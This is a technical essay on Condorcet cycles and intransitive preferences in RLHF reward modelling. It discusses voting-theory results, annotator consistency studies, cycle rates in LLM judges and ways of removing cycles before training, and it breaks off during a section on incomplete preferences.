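A reward model learns from many annotators, and their pooled choices can form a circle even if each annotator has one fixed, transitive ranking. For example, three annotators could each hold one of the professor's three rankings from the last section. Ana always ranks the answers ABC, Ben BCA, and Chloe CAB. Two of the three then prefer A to B (Ana and Chloe), B to C (Ana and Ben), and C to A (Ben and Chloe). Each majority is a different pair of annotators, so none of them holds all three majority views.

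This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in the 1780s. The triangle inequality also applies to groups, so if every member's preferences are transitive, the three majorities in the cycle cannot all exceed two thirds.

The cycle also depends on who is in the group. Suppose there are many annotators, each with one of these three rankings. Only those who rank like Ana prefer A to C, so if they make up more than half of the pool, the majority order is ABC. A cycle exists only if each ranking is held by less than half of the annotators. A developer whose annotators have a different mix of rankings from the public could therefore miss a cycle that exists among the public, or find one that doesn't. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the broader point that training on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors optimises an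 implicit rule for combining their votes rather than society's preferences.

### When majority preferences fit a reward

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of answers is tied, a scalar reward can represent majority preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. By their definition, a reward represents majority preferences if, whenever more than half of the annotators prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher reward.

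As shown earlier, a cycle rules out a reward whatever the link function. To prove the converse, that a reward exists if there is no cycle, we first line up the answers so that each one beats the next. We add them one at a time, placing each new answer just ahead of the first answer it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Every answer ahead of the new one beats it, so each answer in the line still beats the next.

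Now suppose there is no cycle. Then each answer beats all the later ones. If a later answer beat an earlier one, that win would form a cycle with the chain of wins leading from the earlier answer to the later one. A developer can therefore give the last answer a reward of 1, the one before it 2, and so on up the line.

Checking triples of answers is enough to tell whether there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle until only three answers remain.

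### How likely is a cycle?

Liu and colleagues call their result an impossibility because they also prove that cycles are almost certain when there are enough answers. That proof depends on a model of how annotators' rankings arise. In the simplest version, which voting theorists call impartial culture, each annotator independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely.

With three annotators and three answers, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. The majority is circular only if the annotators hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, or the three reverse rankings, one each. Each set can be shared out in six ways, which gives 12 combinations, or one in 18. For $n$ answers, Liu and colleagues divide the answers into separate groups of three. Each group has its own one-in-18 chance, so

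$$P(\text{no cycle})\le\left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3\rfloor}.$$

The chance of one or more cycles is therefore at least 16 per cent with nine answers, 44 per cent with 30 and 99.7 per cent with 300. The true figures are higher because this calculation ignores triples that mix answers from different groups.

The more general Luce model gives each answer a positive weight, so some answers can be better than others. It draws an annotator's first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then the second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance of a cycle still approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

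However, the Luce model is a poor basis for an argument against scalar rewards, because a scalar reward fits its population perfectly. If A and B have weights $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, a random annotator ranks A above B with probability $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards $\ln\lambda_A$ and $\ln\lambda_B$. Impartial culture is the special case where all rewards are equal. The cycles in the theorem come entirely from asking a small panel.

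A larger panel can make a majority cycle much less likely. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, three random annotators produce a cycle about 1.1 per cent of the time, while 101 annotators produce one less than once in 100,000 times. The theorem holds the number of annotators fixed while the number of answers grows without limit, and Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when both grow. Their result shows that the majority of a few annotators will probably contradict any reward somewhere in a large enough set of answers, but not that the preferences of the wider public will.

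Liu and colleagues give another estimate that does not rely on small panels. They let the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers take any values that add up to one, and find that about 6 per cent of these combinations are circular. This treats every mixture of opinions as equally likely, but real opinions tend to be related. Suppose annotators disagree only about length, and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal length. Then nobody ranks the medium answer last. If most people prefer the short answer to the medium one, they must rank the long answer last, so the short answer beats both others and there is no cycle. The economist Duncan Black proved in the 1940s that preferences with a single peak along a line never produce a majority cycle.

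Impartial culture is also close to a worst case for cycles. In *The Impartial Culture Maximizes the Probability of Majority Cycles* (2003), Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman proved that, with three options, any departure from impartial culture makes cycles less likely in very large samples, unless the population's own majority preferences are circular. Liu and colleagues themselves call impartial culture a strong and often unrealistic assumption.

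### Cycles in elections and surveys

Impartial culture predicts a cycle about 8.8 per cent of the time with three candidates and very many voters. In *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections*, Tideman and Plassmann (2012) found cycles in 0.7 per cent of 883 sets of three candidates from 84 elections with ranked ballots. In American surveys that asked people how warmly they felt about politicians, the figure was 0.4 per cent.

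Van Deemen (2014), in *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox*, found a higher rate in 37 earlier studies, with the paradox in 25 of 265 elections, or 9.4 per cent. Some of these elections had few voters or many candidates, and both make a cycle more likely. Researchers are also more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without, so the true rate is probably lower. But large electorates do sometimes have cycles. Liu and colleagues cite Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), who found one in Danish voters' preferences for prime minister.

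Even when any one triple is unlikely to be circular, a large set of answers can be likely to contain a cycle. Thirty answers contain 4,060 triples. If 0.7 per cent of them were circular, there would be about 28 circular triples, and no scalar reward could match every majority preference. But a reward could still match the majorities in nearly all of the triples, so the word "impossibility" makes the failure sound much more serious than it is.

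These rates may not carry over to language models. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that differences between elections and RLHF affect how results about voting apply. An election has a few candidates and many voters, while a prompt has almost unlimited possible answers, and often only one person compares any two of them. Politicians also tend to fall on a left-right spectrum, which makes cycles rarer, while answers differ in many ways at once. But annotators probably agree more about a wrong answer to a factual question than voters do about a party.

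### Why RLHF can work anyway

Even when the majority preferences form an order, training may not find it. As in the earlier example of a cycle, a fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts the right total number of wins for each answer. If every pair is compared equally often, a higher reward means more predicted wins, so the rewards rank the answers by total wins. Voting theorists call this the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues showed its connection to RLHF in 2024.

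*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses five people and three colours to illustrate the problem. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the majority order is blue, red, green. But across all the pairwise votes, red wins seven, blue six and green two. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives red a reward 0.31 higher than blue's. It predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, but only 40 per cent do.

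Red wins only because green is an option, and blue would win if green were removed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related weakness of the Borda count, in which adding similar options can change the winner. The survey also suggests that the Borda count may help explain why models feel like "the safe average", since it favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones.

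An answer like blue, which beats every other answer by a majority, is called a Condorcet winner. A method that always ranks such an answer first is Condorcet consistent. A method that reproduces the whole majority order whenever there is one has pairwise majority consistency. Bradley–Terry training generally has neither property. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF still works well in practice.

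They assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of answers to a prompt, because they say annotation is expensive. Different annotators may compare different pairs, and even one annotator's choices may be circular. They prove that reward modelling has both properties under these conditions.

Each pair has only one vote, so an answer's total wins equal the number of answers it beats. With $n$ answers, a Condorcet winner has $n-1$ wins and every other answer has at most $n-2$. If the votes follow a complete order, the totals are $n-1$, $n-2$ and so on down to 0. Training then pushes the rewards apart without limit but keeps them in the right order.

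This proof is correct, but the "majority" for each pair is a single person's choice. Suppose that for each pair of colours, we pick one of the five people at random to compare them, choosing from all five each time. Blue then comes first in 36 per cent of the datasets and red in 40 per cent. In the other 24 per cent, the votes form a cycle and all three colours tie. The reward model fits each dataset accurately, but the dataset often differs from the group's preferences.

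Reward models also give similar answers similar scores. If thousands of prompts each have one comparison between a concise answer and a thorough one, the model in effect learns from thousands of votes on concise against thorough answers. Those votes will be divided, so the condition of one vote per pair effectively no longer holds, and the Borda count's problems can return. Xiao and colleagues' result therefore explains how RLHF can fit sparse data well, but not why the resulting model would satisfy most users.

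The conditions also permit cycles that some labelling procedures would prevent. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its InstructGPT project, in which each annotator ranked four to nine answers to a prompt. An annotator who ranks all the answers cannot produce a cycle among them. Xiao and colleagues allow for cycles because they know of no requirement that annotators give a strict ranking.

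They describe RLHF's consistency as "largely incidental" and warn that it could disappear if developers collect several votes on each pair. In that case, they recommend replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Training then ranks answers by how many others they beat, a method called the Copeland rule, which puts blue first in the example with five people. The drawback is that a three-to-two majority counts as much as a unanimous one. The rule also leaves Ana, Ben and Chloe's three answers tied, because each beats one other.

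### What anonymous votes cannot show

Most preference datasets record which answer won but not how the annotator would choose on another day, so it is hard to tell what causes a cycle in the pooled votes. Suppose the votes favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three. Ana, Ben and Chloe would produce these votes if they did equal shares of the work. So would a group of people who each move between those three rankings, as the professor does, and so would people who all prefer in the same circle but make a mistake on one choice in three.

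| | Fixed disagreement | Changing rankings | Circular preferences with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled votes for A over B, B over C and C over A | 2/3 each | 2/3 each | 2/3 each |
| How often an annotator makes the same choice on the same pair on another day | always | 56% | 56% |
| How often an annotator's choices on all three pairs in one sitting form a circle | never | never | 33% |

Anonymous votes provide only the first row. The second row separates fixed disagreement from the other two explanations, and requires annotator identities and repeated questions. The third separates circular preferences from changing rankings, and requires each annotator to judge all three pairs before a ranking has time to change. Annotators will probably show a mixture of the three explanations, and may remember their earlier answers. If repeating questions isn't practical, identities still help, because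 someone who favours concise answers across many different prompts probably has a stable preference.

A good fit to the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't show whether judgments vary within people or between them, because both kinds of variation can lead to the same formula. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from one decision maker whose perception of each option varies at random. Sun and colleagues derive it from biases that differ between annotators.

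Anonymous pairwise votes can also hide how annotators disagree, even if each annotator has a fixed ranking. Suppose half of one group ranks three answers ABC and the other half ranks them CBA, while half of a second group ranks them BAC and the other half CAB. Both groups split evenly on every pair, but B is nobody's favourite in the first group and the favourite of half the people in the second. This is an example of the result by Qin and colleagues that Raheja and Pochhi report.

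Asking each person to rank all three answers would distinguish the two groups. But if the rankings are anonymous, we cannot distinguish Ana, Ben and Chloe from three people who keep changing their rankings. Rankings also cannot show that a person's preferences are circular, because putting the answers in order forces the person to break the circle.

If annotators disagree but each person's ranking stays fixed, a developer can fit everyone's choices with a separate reward for each person. If their rankings change, each person's reward must also depend on the occasion. If an individual's own preferences are circular, no scalar reward can fit that person's choices.

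### Why a richer representation can expose more conflict

So far, we have assumed that the reward model can give each answer its own score. In practice, the final layer computes the score only from the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, a list of numbers also called an embedding, so two answers with the same representation must get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the representation therefore determines how much of the annotators' disagreement the reward model has to handle.

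In the example, the pooled votes form a cycle. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. Two yes-or-no features describe the answers. A has only the first, B has only the second, and C has both. If the representation contains only the first feature, A and C look identical. B loses to A as often as it beats C, so it appears evenly matched with both. Equal rewards fit these apparent frequencies perfectly, and the cycle is invisible. Adding the second feature lets the model tell all three answers apart, but no scalar reward can fit the cycle this reveals.

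Dong and colleagues measure this with the excess loss, which is how much worse a reward model predicts the pooled choices than someone who knew the true frequencies. They prove that it is exactly the sum of an embedding loss, which comes from treating different answers as the same, and an agreement cost, which comes from visible frequencies that the reward fails to match. In the example, the lowest possible excess loss is 0.057 per comparison with either one feature or two, but it is all embedding loss with one and all agreement cost with two.

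They also prove a lower limit on the total for a representation with $d$ dimensions, provided that the reward's predictions are no more extreme than the frequencies visible through the representation:

$$\text{excess loss}\ \ge\ 2e_d+\tfrac12\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P_d^{\delta}.$$

Here $e_d$ is the average squared difference between the true frequencies and the visible ones. $\bar P_d^{\delta}$ is a weighted probability that three random answers form a visible cycle in which every majority is at least $\tfrac12+\delta$, and $\ell_\delta$ is the log-odds of $\tfrac12+\delta$. $e_d$ stays the same or falls as each new dimension adds detail to the representation. Visible cycles tend to become more common, although Dong and colleagues prove this only for a lower bound on their probability.

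They tested the theory on artificial data and on three real datasets: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they take this as evidence that adding dimensions can make a reward model worse.

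If each larger representation keeps everything in the smaller one, the final layer can give the new features zero weight and produce the same rewards as before. The lowest achievable total loss on the same data therefore cannot rise. If the measured total does rise, there must be another cause, such as incomplete training or too few comparisons to estimate the extra rewards. A richer representation moves loss from the first part to the second, which exposes existing conflict to the reward model without creating any.

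A rising agreement cost doesn't prove that there are Condorcet cycles either, because it also rises when the majority preferences form a transitive order but the frequencies don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. The source of any cycles is clearer in the joke and sushi data than in most preference datasets. Each person's ratings or rankings are transitive by construction, so any cycles must come from pooling different people.

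## How often do preference data for language models contain cycles?

A preference cycle among three answers can appear in a dataset only if annotators compare all three pairs, and most preference datasets contain just one pair per prompt. This is true of conversations from Chatbot Arena and of Anthropic's early data on helpful and harmless answers. Such data can't contain a cycle even if the annotators' preferences are cyclic.

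Other datasets cover several answers per prompt but record people's judgments as an order. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT ranked the answers, and participants in PRISM, an international study of what people want from chatbots, scored up to four answers on a 100-point scale. One person's scores of 80, 60 and 40 put three answers in order, so the pairs derived from those scores cannot form a cycle.

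Even a very large dataset may be useless for finding cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to 300,000 questions, or more than four per question. Over 95 per cent of these comparisons must come from SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments. Its creators assumed that readers prefer comment A to comment B if A appeared later and still has the higher score. Comparisons made this way cannot form a cycle, because a comment in the cycle would need a higher score than itself.

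| Dataset | What people did | Could the data contain a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena conversations | Compared one pair of answers per prompt | No |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Compared one pair of answers per conversation | No |
| PRISM | Scored up to four answers | No |
| SHP-2 | Voted on comments, which gives each a score | No |
| InstructGPT | Ranked four to nine answers | Only if several annotators rank the same answers |
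| MT-Bench | Compared pairs from six answers to each of 80 questions | Yes |
| Jokes | Compared pairs of jokes | Yes, but few triples are complete |
| Moral Machine | Chose whom a self-driving car should hit | Yes, in the pooled votes |

MT-Bench comes closest to providing the data a test would need. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, count 1,689 human judgments of its first-turn answers. Each of the 80 questions has six answers, which make 15 pairs. The resulting 1,200 pairs have an average of about 1.4 votes each, far too few to estimate how often people choose each answer. Dong and colleagues fitted reward models to these judgments, but agreement with the judgments can fall even without any cycle.

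The joke data have more votes per pair but hardly any complete triples. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes a collection of 4,030 jokes in which each joke appears in 14 pairs and five people judged each pair. If the collectors had paired the jokes at random, only about 370 of the nearly 11 billion possible triples would have votes on all three pairs. The Moral Machine has votes from a great many people, but they chose between characters in a crash rather than texts.

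Researchers do not seem to have a good measurement of how often people's preferences among language-model answers form cycles. The cycle rates they quote come from LLM judges, language models that compare answers in place of people.

### How often annotators agree with each other and with themselves

Agreement between annotators is indirect evidence about cycles because it limits how common some kinds can be. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.428 overall. It was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and lowest for the arts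 (0.348).

If each expert takes the majority side with probability $p$, two experts agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so agreement of 71.4 per cent corresponds to $p=0.83$. By the earlier triangle inequality, the three majorities in a Condorcet cycle cannot all exceed two thirds if every expert's ranking is transitive. Such a cycle therefore needs at least one pair on which the majority is smaller than the 83 per cent average.

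Annotators in *SocialArena* (2026), a study of social intelligence in language models, chose among four labels instead of two. All three annotators agreed on 39 per cent of the samples, two of three agreed on 53 per cent, and all three differed on 8 per cent. Random guessing would have produced 6, 56 and 38 per cent. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read the answers, annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, which suggests that disagreement comes partly from indecision.

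Like other anonymous votes, these figures cannot show whether different people disagree or the same person judges inconsistently. Separating the two requires a retest, in which the same annotator judges the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0 per cent of the time. When they had first called an answer slightly better, they chose it again in only 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance. In the other 46 cases, they chose the same side 34 times, or 74 per cent.

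Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but people with fixed preferences who made few mistakes would have repeated nearly all their choices. The ten people's agreement with themselves was no higher than the experts' agreement with each other in the study of research reports. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but some of the apparent disagreement between annotators is probably inconsistency within individual annotators.

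Judgments of similarity may be steadier than preferences. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged the similarity of two answers consistently when they saw the same pair again after a long delay and in the reverse order. But a person can be sure how similar two answers are without preferring either one.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some annotators have no preference to report. The paper starts from work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever they notice, so they may form a different one next time.

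Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly average out, so the inconsistency seems to push ratings in a particular direction. However, inconsistent annotators may also hold different opinions from consistent ones, in which case removing them changes whose views are counted as well as the amount of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

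### How many cycles does noise produce?

Because annotators are inconsistent, some of their choices will form cycles by chance. The simplest baseline is a judge who tosses a coin for each pair. Comparing three responses takes three tosses, which have eight equally likely outcomes. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so on average a quarter of this judge's triples are cyclic.

A judge with real preferences produces fewer. If the choices are independent, the chance of a cycle is

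$$P(A\succ B)\,P(B\succ C)\,P(C\succ A)+P(B\succ A)\,P(C\succ B)\,P(A\succ C).$$

A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly can still produce cycles by chance. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the judge prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.731 each, and A to C with probability 0.881. If the judge compares each pair once, independently, the probability of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 = 0.064. The probability of the reverse cycle is 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881, also 0.064, so 12.7 per cent of triples form a cycle on average. With rewards of 4, 2 and 0, the three preference probabilities rise to 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982, and the cycle rate falls to 2.8 per cent.

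The judge with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 is also about as consistent as the participants in the retest. When asked about the same pair on two independent occasions, this judge repeats its choice 61 per cent of the time for each of the two closer pairs and 79 per cent of the time for A and C. The average is 67 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the participants. If people are this inconsistent, about one triple in eight would be cyclic even if every person had a scalar reward, so finding that rate in human data would give researchers no reason to look for circular preferences.

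In fact, no rate up to a quarter can rule out fixed scores by itself, whatever link function turns them into probabilities. Suppose the scores put A first and C last, and write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and A over C. The gap between A and C is the largest, so $c$ is at least as large as $a$ and $b$, and all three are at least one half. The cycle rate is

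$$ab(1-c)+(1-a)(1-b)c.$$

This falls as $c$ rises, so it is highest when $c$ equals the larger of $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is larger, the expression simplifies to $a(1-a)$, which is at most one quarter. The same holds for $b$.

### Using the direction of cycles as a test

The two products in the Bradley–Terry example were equal, and this is no coincidence. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{P(A\succ B)\,P(B\succ C)\,P(C\succ A)}{P(B\succ A)\,P(C\succ B)\,P(A\succ C)}=e^{(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)}=e^0=1.$$

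In a Bradley–Terry model, the score differences around a loop always sum to zero, as in the earlier loop test. A Bradley–Terry judge is therefore just as likely to produce the cycle from A to B to C and back as the reverse cycle. If one direction is clearly more common, the model is wrong. Tversky made a similar argument about the cycles in his students' choices.

Researchers can run this test without repeated judgments of the same pair. They can collect one vote on each pair in many triples of answers, from different prompts, and count the cycles in each direction. The rewards may differ between prompts, because under Bradley–Terry the two directions are equally likely on every prompt. But researchers have to label the answers by something other than the votes, such as their length or the model that wrote them, so that directions are comparable across prompts. Among 100 independent cycles,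 Bradley–Terry predicts 50 in each direction with a standard deviation of 5, so a split of 65 to 35 would be strong evidence against it. If one in eight triples produced a cycle, collecting 100 cycles would take about 800 triples.

The same annotator should judge all three pairs in a triple. If a different annotator judges each pair, disagreement between them can make a cycle in one direction more common than its reverse, even when each annotator fits the Bradley–Terry model. For example, if we pick Ana, Ben or Chloe at random for each pair, we have a two-thirds chance of recording each majority preference in the cycle. The cycle then appears eight times as often as its reverse, although none of the three makes cyclic choices.

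If one direction of a cycle is more common than the other, that is evidence against the Bradley–Terry formula, but an ordering may still exist. In the earlier example, people choose A over B and B over C 73 per cent of the time each, and A over C 75 per cent of the time. One direction of the cycle is therefore 2.4 times as common as the other, yet a scalar reward with a different link function fits these frequencies.

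MT-Bench would partly suit this test because the same six models answer every question. However, it has few votes, and many of its triples combine votes from different people.

### Cycles in the choices of LLM judges

Researchers have tested LLM judges for cycles much more thoroughly than human judges, because a language model can compare every pair without fatigue. The studies count cycles in different ways, so their rates are hard to compare.

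| Study | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions on which three models' answers form a cycle | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | The same | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Triples of long answers | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout | The same | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-flash | The same | 15.3% |
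| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3, 8B and 70B | UltraFeedback samples with intransitive choices | 10.8% and 7.6% |
| *Taming the Judge* | Several, including GPT-5 | Prompts with any cycle among four answers | 4.9% on average, up to 6.7% |

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers from three models at a time. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's choices formed cycles on 4.0 per cent of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5 per cent when they were similar. Noise around a single score would also produce more cycles among similar models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was always close to the 25 per cent expected from random choices, probably because it could hardly tell the answers apart. GPT-4-Turbo's choices among 20 models contained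 no cycles when averaged over all instructions.

*Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest average rate of the studies, 4.9 per cent, although its measure should produce the highest. It counts a prompt as conflicted if the preferences among its four answers contain any cycle. If coin tosses decided the six pairwise comparisons, 62.5 per cent of prompts would be conflicted, because only 24 of the 64 possible outcomes follow an order. Four answers contain four triples, and if there are no ties, one or two of them are cyclic in a conflicted prompt. The average rate for triples is therefore only between 1.2 and 2.5 per cent.

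Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable when its first two comparisons already rule out a cycle, as when B beats both A and C. If they left such triples out of their rates, the baseline cycle rate for a judge choosing by coin toss would be one half, because the third toss completes a cycle half the time. They asked each judge about each pair three times and used the majority answer, which removes some of the noise.

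These rates are not evidence about people. On the same kind of data, Gemini-2.5-flash had more than three times the rate of GPT-4o, so the rate depends heavily on the judge. All three judges also matched the human choice on only 68 or 69 per cent of pairs, so they can easily produce cycles that are absent from human choices or miss cycles that are present.

LLM judges also make their own errors. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, while trying to keep its content the same. The judges changed their preference in about 35 per cent of cases when they compared the two answers directly, but in only 9 per cent when they scored each answer separately. Xu and colleagues found that the order of the answers explains some of the cycles but not all. Because researchers usually set these judges to give their most likely response, many of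 the cycles would appear again on a second attempt, whereas a person's cycle may disappear after three days.

A judge can have a low cycle rate and still judge badly. One that always picks the longer answer, for example, never produces a cycle. In *Taming the Judge*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried four prompts on one judge and found that the more accurate prompts produced more conflicts. The least accurate prompt had an accuracy of 76.8 per cent and a conflict rate of 2.3 per cent, while the most accurate had an accuracy of 85.7 per cent and a conflict rate of 6.7 per cent. Ties may be part of the reason. They cannot contribute to a cycle in this measure and they count as mistakes in the accuracy figures, so a prompt that leads to more ties would lower both the conflict rate and the accuracy.

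### Removing cycles before training

Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat cycles as errors and correct them during training. For each prompt, an LLM judge compares every pair of answers from the policy. Their method then removes the fewest judgments needed to break every cycle and gives each answer a reward equal to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

Suppose answer A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. These votes contain three cycles, ABD, ACD and ABCD, and all of them depend on D's win over A. Removing that vote leaves the ranking A, B, C, D, which seems a sensible repair. But if there are only three answers and they form a cycle, removing any one of the three votes breaks it, and each choice puts a different answer first. The method then gives rewards of 1, 0 and −1 to answers that each won once and lost once, whereas counting wins would give them all the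 same reward.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, a model trained with this method scored 52.7. A model trained on plain win rates scored 51.2, one trained after removing votes at random scored 51.6, and one trained after reversing the conflicting votes instead of removing them scored 51.0. Each score is the better of two training runs, so differences of about a point could easily be due to chance.

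*ELSPR* (2025) applies a similar repair to the training data for LLM judges, because earlier attempts to reduce cycles by rewording the judge's prompt had brought little improvement.

More general ways of cleaning preference data can also remove cycles. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. Human annotators checked a small part of the data, and language models labelled more of it using similar human-checked examples as a guide. For much of the rest, the developers kept a label only if it agreed with a reward model trained on the human-checked pairs and with at least one other automatic check.

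Many of the original labels were probably mistakes that a better-informed annotator would correct, and the cleaning seems to remove such errors. When the developers reversed the labels they had discarded during cleaning and added them to the training data, their best reward model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Human checking raised the score by 3.2 points when annotators could use search engines and other tools, but by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the answers.

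If developers clean preference data by keeping only the votes that agree with a scalar reward model, the cleaned data cannot serve as evidence that human preferences fit a scalar reward. Such a model can agree with at most two of the three votes in a cycle, so this filtering breaks every cycle, whether it came from a mistake or from a preference that people would stand by.

### Explaining cycles by several rankings

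Chawla and colleagues keep the cycles and try to explain them. They asked seven language models to compare 50 items in each of four domains: the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and characters from the Moral Machine. The models compared every pair many times, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

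Chawla and colleagues first tested whether noise around a single ranking could produce these choices. Under that explanation, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. This condition, strong stochastic transitivity, is stricter than the weak version. To allow for any link function, they fitted a rising curve to the choice frequencies and simulated new choices from it. The real choices violated the condition more than the simulated ones in nearly all cases, even with the prompt and the order of the options held fixed.

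Their alternative is a mixture of several rankings, much like the professor who ranks meeting places differently on different days. Each time the model makes a choice, it is as if it first picked ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then tosses a coin with probability $\alpha_k$ and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ranking's rewards:

$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_k \pi_k\Big[\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(r_{ik}-r_{jk})\Big].$$

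Chawla and colleagues tested whether the extra rankings did more than fit noise by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. It helped most with half-lives and the Moral Machine, and made little difference for jokes and cities.

Better predictions don't show that the rankings are distinct sets of values. Fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices took about three rankings even for city populations, which have correct answers. Two of them placed Denver third among the 50 cities, and the main one placed it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from errors correlated across items, and that nothing outside the choices confirms the rankings they infer.

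A mixture of rankings does not explain every violation. For Gemma 3 12B's choices about half-lives, jokes and cities, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking, but the first test had found that no single ranking with noise could explain those choices. Something else must be responsible, such as a bias that affects particular pairs of items.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human votes from the Moral Machine. The main ranking, with 59 per cent of the weight, favours children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. A second, with 26 per cent, favours doctors and executives, and a third has the remaining 15 per cent. The votes are pooled, so the rankings could come from different groups of people or from the same people at different moments. In either case, several rankings need not produce a cycle. If people followed these rankings exactly, the majority choice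 in every comparison would match the ranking with 59 per cent, so a scalar reward could represent the majority preferences.

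## What happens when people cannot rank two options?

Some people's preferences are consistent but incomplete, because they cannot rank some pairs of options. This violates the basic assumption of a scalar reward model that any two options can be compared. Incompleteness differs from intransitivity, in which a person can rank every pair but the rankings form a cycle.

Suppose Dana judges answers on accuracy and kindness. She ranks one answer above another only if it is at least as good on both values and better on one. Answer A is kind but contains a small factual error. A+ is the same answer with the error corrected. B is blunt but more accurate than either. So Dana ranks A+ above A but cannot rank B against A or A+.

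Dana's preferences have gaps, but they cannot form a cycle. If X is at least as good as Y on both values, and Y is at least as good as Z on both, then X is at least as good as Z on both. Incomparability and intransitivity are therefore separate failures. However, "not worse than" isn't transitive, even for her. A is not worse than B, and B is not worse than A+, but A is worse than A+.

### How forced choice turns a gap into a cycle

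Most annotation interfaces make Dana pick a winner. Suppose she always picks A+ over A and picks at random in the two pairs she cannot rank.

| A against B | B against A+ | Her three choices together |
|---|---|---|
| picks A | picks A+ | the order A+, A, B |
| picks B | picks B | the order B, A+, A |
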